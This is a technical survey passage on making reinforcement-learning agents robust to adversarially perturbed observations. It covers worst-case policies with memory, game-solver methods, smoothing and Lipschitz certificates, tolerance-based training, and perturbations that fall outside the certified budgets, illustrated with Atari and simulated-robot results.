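The agent's return in an equilibrium is the highest that any policy can guarantee from that start, by the same argument as for the earlier equilibria. Conversely, any other policy that guarantees this return also forms an equilibrium with the same adversary.

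### Why no policy with memory need be best from every start

Kaplowitz and colleagues proved the non-existence result using the three-state example. Their proof starts from S3, but S2 works equally well. Suppose some policy π with memory were an ORP.

1. "Always A1" earns 100 from S2, the most that any policy can earn. So π must also receive a reward of 1 at every step from S2, whatever the adversary shows.
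2. Only A1 pays in S2, so π must begin with A1 on every observation. The agent is then still in S2, where the adversary can again show anything, so π must choose A1 again. By repetition, π chooses A1 with certainty after every sequence of observations.
3. Any sequence that the agent can see in S1 could also have occurred in S2. Starting in S1, it therefore picks A1 forever and earns 0.
4. "A2 once, then A1" earns 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 from S1. So π is not an ORP, which contradicts the assumption.

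As with stationary policies, the argument needs only one observation that fits both S1 and another state. In this example, an ORP therefore exists under the same conditions with or without memory.

### What memory still buys

Memory raises the return the agent can guarantee. The table gives returns calculated from the example with γ = 0.99. They don't depend on what the adversary shows, because these policies don't use observations.

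| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A2 once, then A1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| A2 twice, then A1 | 99.01 | 0 | 99 |
| One of these three, drawn once with equal chances | 66.34 | 66.33 | 66.33 |
| Stationary policy with the highest floor | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| If rewards are visible: A1, then A2 once if A1 paid nothing, then A1 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The first three policies differ only in how many times the agent moves before it stops. Each leaves the agent stuck in S1 from exactly one starting state, so choosing one of them at random succeeds two times in three. An agent with memory can stop moving, but the stationary policy has to keep some chance of A2 at every step, which eventually takes the agent out of S2 and S3 again.

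The random draw guarantees about 66.3, compared with 60.7 for the best stationary policy, and is almost the best possible. A policy that does not see its rewards can average at most 66.7 over three equally likely starts, so it cannot guarantee more than that. Slightly unequal starting probabilities (33.7% for S1, 33.0% for S2 and 33.3% for S3) lower this upper bound to 66.334, and a tiny adjustment to the weights of the draw achieves it.

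This guarantee is an average over the agent's own random draw, and from any starting state, about one run in three earns nothing. The stationary policy always leaves S1 eventually, so a designer who wants to avoid total failure might prefer it despite its lower average.

Memory also raises the best attainable return, against which a tolerance is measured. For each state, some policy with memory reaches 100 from that state, whereas no stationary policy exceeds 60.7 from S1. The best single policy with memory therefore falls about 33.7 short of the best attainable return.

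Most of this shortfall disappears if the agent can see its rewards. A1 gives a reward of 0 in S1 and 1 in the other two states, so the agent can tell whether it is in S1 by trying A1 once. The policy in the last row does this and earns 0 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 100 = 99 from S1. There is still no ORP, because the agent must start with A1 to earn 100 from S2, and starting with A1 in S1 reduces its return by 1.

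Whether an agent can see its rewards once deployed depends on the application. A robot may have no reward signal outside training, and an adversary who alters a game's screen may also be able to alter the displayed score.

### Turning the problem into a game that a program can solve

To find a nearly best policy, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, for which Horák and colleagues had published a solver in 2023. In such a game, two players with opposite interests act at the same time. One sees the true state, and the other sees only its own actions and observations.

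In an SA-MDP, the agent acts after it sees the adversary's choice, so the conversion splits every step into two half-steps.

1. In the true state s, the adversary picks an observation o from B(s), and the agent has only a dummy action. The game moves to a copy of s, and the agent sees o.
2. In the copy, the agent picks an action a, and the adversary has only a dummy action. The game moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent sees a blank signal.

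Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, so two half-steps discount by γ. The agent receives its reward in the second half-step of step t, when the discount is (√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹. Dividing the reward by √γ makes its contribution γᵗR, as in the original problem. Every policy in one game corresponds to exactly one policy in the other, with the same return.

The solver, heuristic search value iteration, works with probability distributions over the true state. For each distribution it reaches, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the return under best play by both sides. Each round begins at the starting distribution and solves a small one-step game by linear programming. It then follows the action and observation where the gap between the bounds matters most, tightening the bounds along the way. Kaplowitz and colleagues adapted the solver so that each player can choose only the actions allowed in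 the current half-step.

The program stops when the upper and lower bounds at the starting distribution differ by at most a chosen ε. Here ε is the allowed gap in return, not the perturbation budget. The agent's policy then guarantees at least the lower bound against every adversary, and the adversary's policy holds every agent to at most the upper bound. This tells a designer, to within ε, how much return is attainable from that starting distribution. Running the program once for each starting state would give the values W°(s) that the tolerance constraint needs.

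The proof that the program stops requires a search parameter D, a distance between probability distributions, to satisfy

D < (1 − √γ)² ε / (largest reward − smallest reward)

where the rewards are those of the converted game. With γ = 0.999, ε = 0.01 and rewards that span a range of 1, D has to be below about 2.5 billionths. Kaplowitz and colleagues call this condition conservative and report much faster convergence in practice.

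### What the experiments found

The first test is a two-move game that Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved by hand. The agent picks A or B. After A, the true state is s2 or s3 with equal probability, and after B it is s1 or s2. The adversary may tell the truth or report s1 as s2, s2 as s3 and s3 as s1, and the agent then picks a final action. They give the game a value of 0.25 if neither side has memory and 0 if both do. A memoryless adversary must treat s2 the same way after A as after B, while one with memory can adapt its reports to the agent's first move.

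The paper concludes that the agent is worse off against an adversary with memory, even if the agent has memory itself. But 0.25 is the most the agent can earn if the adversary has to fix its reports first, not a worst-case value. If the agent commits first to the memoryless policy that the paper lists, the adversary can report s2 as s3 and s3 as s1, and the agent earns −1.5 on average. An agent that commits first can guarantee 0, with or without memory, by ignoring the report and ending with B.

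In general, memory cannot lower the best return an agent can guarantee. The agent can always ignore its memory and follow a stationary policy, and the adversary gains nothing from using memory against such a policy.

The second test used randomly generated games with four actions. Solving took 0.08 seconds on average for games of four steps, 1.5 seconds for six and 52 seconds for eight. One ten-step game had 3.1 million states, and solving it on a laptop took about 37 minutes and 8.6 gigabytes of memory.

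The largest realistic test was the Atari game Freeway, in which the agent made 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the standard start, the agent could play optimally without looking at the screen, so the adversary had no influence. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore let the game run for random lengths of time until they found two similar screens, then started the agent from each with equal probability.

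| Freeway, 12 decisions | Value |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Adversary, neither side with memory (approximate) | 0.759 |

When both sides had memory, the loss under attack was about 60% smaller than without it. The program took only two seconds because merging equivalent states left few situations to consider.

The attack budget was larger than in most Atari experiments. It allowed a Euclidean distance of up to 500 between the original and altered images, or about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. The usual limit is 1/255, or one grey level per pixel. An adversary under that limit can make two screens look identical only if they differ by at most two levels per pixel, which is a distance of at most about 367 at this resolution. The two starting screens were 487 apart, so the adversary could not have made the agent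 confuse them under the usual limit.

### The distance to deep agents

Twelve decisions of 30 frames cover about six seconds of play, in which the agent scores less than one point on average. The deep agents in the earlier Freeway tests play whole games and score around 30. The solver also needs a complete list of the reachable states and their transition probabilities, so it can't be used on the simulated robots, whose sensor readings are continuous.

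Faster computers would not close this gap, because every two additional steps in the random games multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. At that rate, a 20-step game would take the same laptop between 200 and 1,700 years. Solving time grows more slowly in games with many equivalent states, such as the Freeway test, but Kaplowitz and colleagues expect roughly exponential growth in general because the number of possible histories grows that way.

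They suggest replacing the exact solver with searches of limited depth or with neural networks that learn through self-play. Either could handle larger problems but would no longer guarantee the agent's worst-case return. Recurrent agents such as those trained with ATLA already work at the scale of the simulated robots, but their robustness scores are reliable only if the attacks used to test them are strong.

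## 2021 to 2026: choosing the budget, the certificate and the tolerated loss

A designer setting a strict constraint has to choose which observations the adversary may show, how much return the agent may lose, and how to check the result. These choices depend on one another, and some combinations are impossible for any policy to meet.

### The smallest tolerance in the three-state example

In the three-state example, the best worst-case value a stationary policy can reach is about 60.7 from S1 and 100 from each of S2 and S3. A tolerance constraint requires a single policy to come within δ of all three values, and a short calculation gives the smallest δ for which such a policy exists.

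As before, it is enough to consider policies that pick A2 with a fixed probability q. At q = 0, the agent falls 60.7 short of the best value from S1 and reaches the best value from the other two states. As q rises, the shortfall from S1 shrinks and the shortfall from S3 grows. Both are about 25.5 at q ≈ 0.0064, so no stationary policy can meet a tolerance below that.

The same equations give the strictest achievable version of two other requirements.

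| Requirement at every state | Strictest achievable version | q | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from the best value of at most δ | δ = 25.5 | 0.0064 | 35.2 | 89.7 | 74.5 |
| At least a given share of the best value | 71% | 0.010 | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| At least a common floor | 60.7 | 0.097 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 63.5 |

If a designer asks for a tolerance of 10 here, every training run will fail, however good the algorithm. But any q between about 0.06 and 0.156 meets a floor of 60. The policy that comes closest to all three best values falls almost 25 points below that floor.

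A floor is also easier to check than a tolerance. Checking a floor requires a lower bound on one policy's worst-case return, while checking a tolerance also requires the best return that any policy could guarantee from each state. For deep agents, nobody knows that best return. Even one policy's worst-case return is hard to bound from below, and scores under attack give only upper bounds on it.

### Certifying single actions

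Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, obtained lower bounds for DQN agents by randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification. The agent makes many copies of its observation and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each. It averages the network's action values over the copies and takes the action with the highest average. These averages change only slowly as the observation changes, so each state has a certified radius

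r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(u₁) − Φ⁻¹(u₂) ]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest value the network can output and 1 the highest. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below r changes the action.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed agent, not the original network. It holds only with high confidence, because the agent estimates the averages from a finite sample. More noise makes the averages smoother but brings the values of the two best actions closer together, so the best noise level σ depends on the game. Wu and colleagues used σ up to 1.0 on Freeway, but found 0.01 to 0.03 suitable for most agents on Pong.

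The Euclidean budget is much stricter than it looks next to the usual per-pixel limit. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 84/255, or about 0.33. A certificate therefore needs a radius of at least 0.33 to cover the usual Atari budget of 1/255 per pixel on a single frame. A radius of 0.086 covers a change of only about a quarter of a grey level in every pixel.

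The rescaling is a weak point, because nobody knows the full range of a network's outputs. Wu and colleagues estimate it from a sample of states. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, show that the radius depends heavily on this estimate. With σ = 0.1, 100 noisy copies and average values of 3 and −3 for the two best actions, the radius is 0.007 if outputs can range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. An estimate that is too narrow could therefore make the radius twelve times too large.

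However, Wu and colleagues clip the network's outputs to the estimated range before averaging. An agent that also clips them when deployed keeps its guarantee even if the estimate is wrong, because the clipped values cannot leave the range. The overestimate affects an agent that acts on unclipped values.

Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by using the share of noisy copies in which each action ranks best, which always lies between 0 and 1. To reach a radius of 0.33 with σ = 0.1, the same action must rank best in about 99.95% of copies.

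### From actions to returns

Certificates for individual actions provide little information about the return if some steps lack one. Wu and colleagues therefore compute a series of radii for each state. A perturbation smaller than the first radius cannot change the action, one smaller than the second leaves only the two best actions possible, and so on. For a given budget, a search follows every possible course of the episode and reports the lowest return.

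This method needs a deterministic environment. The number of possible trajectories can grow very quickly, although the search saves time by pruning and reusing results. On Freeway, the certified return of the more robust agents equalled their measured score under a PGD attack over a wide range of budgets. Where the two are equal, a stronger attack with the same budget cannot lower the score further. On Pong, the search gave nonzero guarantees only for small σ and small budgets.

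Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward without requiring any single action to stay the same. Their agent adds noise once to each new observation and acts on the result. Suppose it reaches a certain score with probability p when there is no attack. Under attack, it still reaches that score with probability at least

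Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where B limits the Euclidean length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. If p is 99%, the guarantee is about 91% for B = σ, 63% for B = 2σ and 25% for B = 3σ.

The adversary may choose each perturbation after seeing the earlier noise and the agent's earlier actions, so proofs for image classifiers do not cover this case. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an adversary still cannot push the probability below what an adversary could reach by putting its whole budget into a single coordinate of the first observation. They also constructed an environment and a policy for which this bound is exact, so any tighter bound must use further knowledge of the task.

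They tested four tasks and estimated each guarantee from 10,000 episodes. In a single round of Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent's score under an actual attack. The method also worked for a car with continuous acceleration, for which there is no useful certificate that actions stay unchanged. In a full game of Pong, however, the guarantees weakened as the game grew longer.

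If the adversary has a separate budget for each step, the certificate weakens as episodes get longer, because a limit of ε per step allows a combined perturbation of size up to ε√H over H steps. A round of Pong takes about 100 steps, so changing every pixel by 1/255 throughout gives B ≈ 3.3. Even the modest guarantee for B = σ would then require noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would obliterate the image. These certificates suit an adversary who can interfere only briefly or with small parts of the image.

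Much stricter tolerances are possible against an adversary of that kind. In the three-state example, the Bellman-optimal policy loses exactly 1 point for each wrong action, discounted by when it happens. An adversary who can falsify only ten observations can take away at most about 9.6 points. The policy still earns at least 90.4 from every state, so a tolerance of 10 is feasible, whereas the smallest feasible tolerance against an adversary without this limit is 25.5.

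*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same smoothed agents but applies an optimization that bounds their average total reward directly, instead of deriving the bound from the probabilities of individual scores.

### What smoothing costs

Adding noise to an agent that has never trained with it can ruin its play. Sun and colleagues measured this on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. In the table, they scale the scores so that an ordinary DQN agent scores 1 without an attack, then average them over the three games. The attacks may change each pixel by the stated amount, and attacks on smoothed agents account for the noise.

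| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DQN, smoothed afterwards | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SA-DQN | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| SA-DQN, smoothed afterwards | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| RADIAL, smoothed afterwards | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| S-DQN | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

At a budget of 0.01, smoothing cut RADIAL's score under attack by more than two thirds. A certificate for such an agent may be valid, but it guarantees only a low return.

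Sun and colleagues' method, S-DQN, places a second network in front of the agent to remove the noise. They train only this network, so that the cleaned image resembles the original and leads to accurate action values. This recovers nearly all of the lost return, which suggests that most of the loss occurs because the agents were not trained with noise.

The choice of attack matters as much for smoothed agents as for agents without smoothing. On Freeway, an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 0.05 lowered S-DQN's score only from 34 to 32, but an attack that included the same kind of noise the agent uses for smoothing in its search for a perturbation lowered the score to 6.6. On RoadRunner, the score was 47,480 without an attack, 17,740 under ordinary PGD and 0 under the adapted attack. Earlier tests of smoothed DQN agents used ordinary PGD and so probably overstated their robustness. For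 PPO agents, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of attack.

With continuous actions, smoothing can only guarantee that the action stays within a range. The smoothed PPO agent uses the median of the network's outputs over noisy copies of the observation. If a perturbation is no larger than σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original outputs. Whether that range is narrow enough to be safe depends on the robot.

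### Building the limit into the network

A network can also be designed to have limited sensitivity, so that the agent needs no noise. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that scores each action. If no coordinate of the observation changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε. The best action's score can therefore fall by at most ε while another's rises by at most ε, so a best action that leads by at least 2ε cannot be overtaken.

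This guarantee holds with certainty, applies to the network that chooses the agent's actions, and uses the same kind of budget as most attacks on deep agents. Checking it at a given state requires reading the scores only once.

Nie and colleagues train the agent to maximize reward under the strict constraint that its best action must outscore every other action by at least 2ε at every state. If small perturbations connect the whole state space, the earlier chain argument implies that only an agent that always takes the same action meets this constraint. For example, suppose the agent should go left below position 0.5 and right above it. The two actions' scores are equal at 0.5, and the gap between them can grow by at most 2 per unit of distance from there. With ε = 0.05, the gap cannot reach the required 0.1 at any position closer than 0.05 to the boundary.

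In practice, the method requires less. An ordinary agent first plays without an attack and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. The limited network then learns to copy those actions, with a penalty where its lead is too small. A weight λ balances copying against the size of the lead. If an attack changes one action, the agent may reach states outside the recorded play, where it has not learned good actions or large leads.

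The loss of return comes from the policies that such a network cannot represent. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) tested Pong agents with different limits on their sensitivity. Two of the architectures combined strong play with robustness at limits of 20 or more. At stricter limits, the choice of architecture mattered more, and some agents never learned to earn a positive reward. A designer who sets this limit knows how sensitive the network's output can be to its input, but cannot directly infer how much return the agent will lose.

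### Ranking return above robustness

A designer who cannot accept much loss in normal use may prefer to limit that loss first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for ranked objectives. The agent maximizes the first objective and uses the second only to choose among policies that are best on the first. The paper proves that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense.

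*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) applies the idea to disturbed observations. Its method looks for the most robust policy among those whose natural return is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. The tolerance therefore guarantees performance when there is no attack, but it does not guarantee any particular level of robustness.

In the three-state example, the tolerated loss can greatly affect robustness, measured here as the worst-case value when the agent starts in S1. With a tolerance of zero, only the Bellman-optimal policy qualifies, and it guarantees nothing. With a tolerance of 20, the agent could pick A2 with probability 0.3 when it sees S1 and 0.1 when it sees S2 or S3. It then earns 80.3 without an attack and at least 33.3 under any attack. A tolerance of 39.3 allows the policy that guarantees 60.7.

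The floor in the 2026 method of Andam and colleagues reverses this order, putting the worst case first and then maximizing the natural return. This suits a task where one failure under attack would be intolerable, whereas putting natural return first suits a task where attacks are rare and every point lost in normal use matters a lot.

### Fixing the loss and solving for the budget

So far the designer has chosen the perturbations and asked how much return the agent might lose. Two studies from 2026 instead start with a finished policy and an acceptable loss, and look for the largest perturbations the policy can tolerate.

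In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) study partially observable MDPs in which the real observation probabilities may differ from the designer's model, for example because a sensor has aged. Given a policy and a minimum value, their method finds the largest deviation δ for which the policy's value never falls below that minimum.

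The search works because the worst-case value never rises as δ grows, since a larger δ allows every model that a smaller δ allowed. The algorithm picks a trial δ, computes the worst-case value and moves δ up or down, halving the remaining interval each time.

The difficulty of each step depends on whether the errors can change over time. If the observation probabilities may depend on the whole history, it is enough to consider those that depend only on the true state and the policy's current memory state, and the step takes polynomial time. If the probabilities are wrong in the same way throughout, the time can grow exponentially, because the same error must apply in every situation. Kraske and colleagues solved problems with tens of thousands of states. The policy must have finite memory, and the designer must know the transition probabilities.

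In the three-state example, if each observation is false with a probability of at most δ, the Bellman-optimal policy still takes the rewarded action at least a fraction 1 − δ of the time, so its worst-case return is 100(1 − δ) from every state. Requiring a return of at least 90 therefore allows up to 10% of observations to be false. Starting from S1, the Bellman-optimal policy does better than the policy with the highest worst-case return under unlimited false observations until about 39% of observations can be false. Treating every observation as potentially false therefore gives up a lot of return if the sensor is usually right.

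### A different budget for each sensor reading

Robots rarely have few enough states to list. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) began by testing how an ordinary PPO agent controlling Hopper reacts to errors in single readings. They added a constant to one reading at a time and averaged the score over 20 episodes. With no constant added, the agent scored 3,548.

| Shifted reading | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.4 |
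|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Height | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

Shifting the torso angle by 0.4 does no visible harm, but the same shift in the torso's angular velocity cuts the score by nearly 90%. The ranking of readings by sensitivity also depends on the size of the shift. At 0.2, height is the most sensitive reading and angular velocity looks almost safe. These are constant shifts in one direction, not worst-case attacks, so they show how much sensitivity varies between readings but don't establish a safe budget for any of them.

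Chen and colleagues give each reading i its own budget r_i(s), which can change from state to state. They seek the largest total budget, averaged over the states the policy visits, such that no adversary within these budgets can lower the discounted return by more than a tolerance β.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a robot, because an attack changes which states the robot visits. The method therefore averages over the states visited without an attack and adds a penalty, with weight α, for changes in the policy's behaviour. It then approximates the effect of small perturbations with a quadratic function. A reading gets a small budget where the policy reacts strongly to it, or where changing it would quickly lower the estimated return. A single factor, calculated from β, scales all the budgets.

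The intrinsic neighbourhoods in the ISA-MDP also vary from state to state, but computing them requires the optimal action values. This method needs only estimates for the policy it tests.

### How well the tolerance held

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the actual loss can exceed β when the penalized constraint holds:

excess loss ≤ γ² G² / [ 2α (1 − γ)³ ]

G is the largest absolute advantage, or the most that any action can be better or worse than the policy's average in a given state. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 490,000 G²/α. Their values of α lie between 0.0075 and 0.25, so the limit is at least 1.96 million G². Even if G were only 0.1, the limit would be at least about 19,600, while the highest average discounted return in their tests is about 424.

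Raising α enough to make the guarantee useful would shrink the budgets to almost nothing. If G is 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 5 would require an α of about 98,000. The bound also leaves out the errors of the quadratic approximation. Like Theorem 5 from 2020, it shows what the loss depends on but doesn't give a useful number, so the evidence that β controls the loss has to come from experiments.

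The experiments covered three robots, four training methods and tolerances of 5, 10, 20 and 40, for 48 combinations. For each, Chen and colleagues took the largest loss under four attacks, including PA-AD. This loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 cases (77%) and within 1.25 times the tolerance in 41. Five of the eleven failures came at the largest tolerance, 40. The worst was an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d that lost 128. Stronger attacks could cause more failures.

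A single budget for all readings predicts the loss far less well. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.1, the SA-PPO agent lost 1.4 points and the ordinary PPO agent lost 253.5. With a tolerance of 20, they lost 4.2 and 17.2 points, respectively.

The result depends heavily on α, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each robot and training method. For a WocaR agent on Hopper with a tolerance of 40, the loss was 21.7 with α = 0.2 but 189 with α = 0.15. A designer has to run attacks to check that α is large enough before relying on the tolerance.

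A robot that falls over late in an episode also loses little discounted return, because with γ = 0.99 a reward 300 steps ahead counts for only about 5% of its undiscounted value. The table shows Hopper agents under the PA-AD attack with a tolerance of 40.

| Training | Loss of discounted return | Episode score, no attack | Episode score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21.0 | 3,472 | 2,490 |
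| SA-PPO | 29.7 | 3,203 | 1,198 |
| WocaR | 21.7 | 3,358 | 1,663 |
| ATLA | 127.7 | 3,228 | 924 |

The first three agents meet the tolerance, but SA-PPO loses more than 60% of its episode score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that discounting gives late rewards too little weight and suggest using average returns instead. Without that change, a designer who cares about performance over whole episodes needs a separate limit on the undiscounted score.

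### Disturbances outside the budget

These guarantees cover only the perturbations in the chosen set. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* tested agents with changes that need no knowledge of the agent, such as moving the image by a pixel or two, rotating it by a few degrees or changing its brightness.

A person would hardly notice some of these changes, but they lie far outside the usual budget. Shifting an image by one pixel, for example, can turn pixels at the edge of a bright object from light to dark. A certificate that covers changes of up to 1/255 per pixel doesn't cover this shift, so an agent can have a perfect certificate and still fail.

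On BankHeist, agents trained with RADIAL or the SA penalty lost all of their score under a shift of one pixel in each direction, and at least 99% of it under a rotation of 1.4 degrees. Ordinary agents did just as badly in both tests, so these results do not show that robust training makes agents more fragile.

The evidence for that stronger claim comes from varying the strength of each change. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 made a robustly trained agent collapse but barely affected an ordinary one. If these are grey levels out of 255, even the smallest shift is three times the usual training budget. In an exception to this pattern, blurring the image on BankHeist lowered the ordinary agent's score by 98%, but lowered the score of the agent trained with the SA penalty by only 0.3%.

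A designer can add shifted, rotated or brighter images to B(s) so that the constraint covers them. But each added image gives the adversary another option, so no policy's worst-case value can rise, and the highest achievable worst-case value may fall. If the adversary can show the same added image in two states that need different actions, an ORP that existed before may no longer exist.
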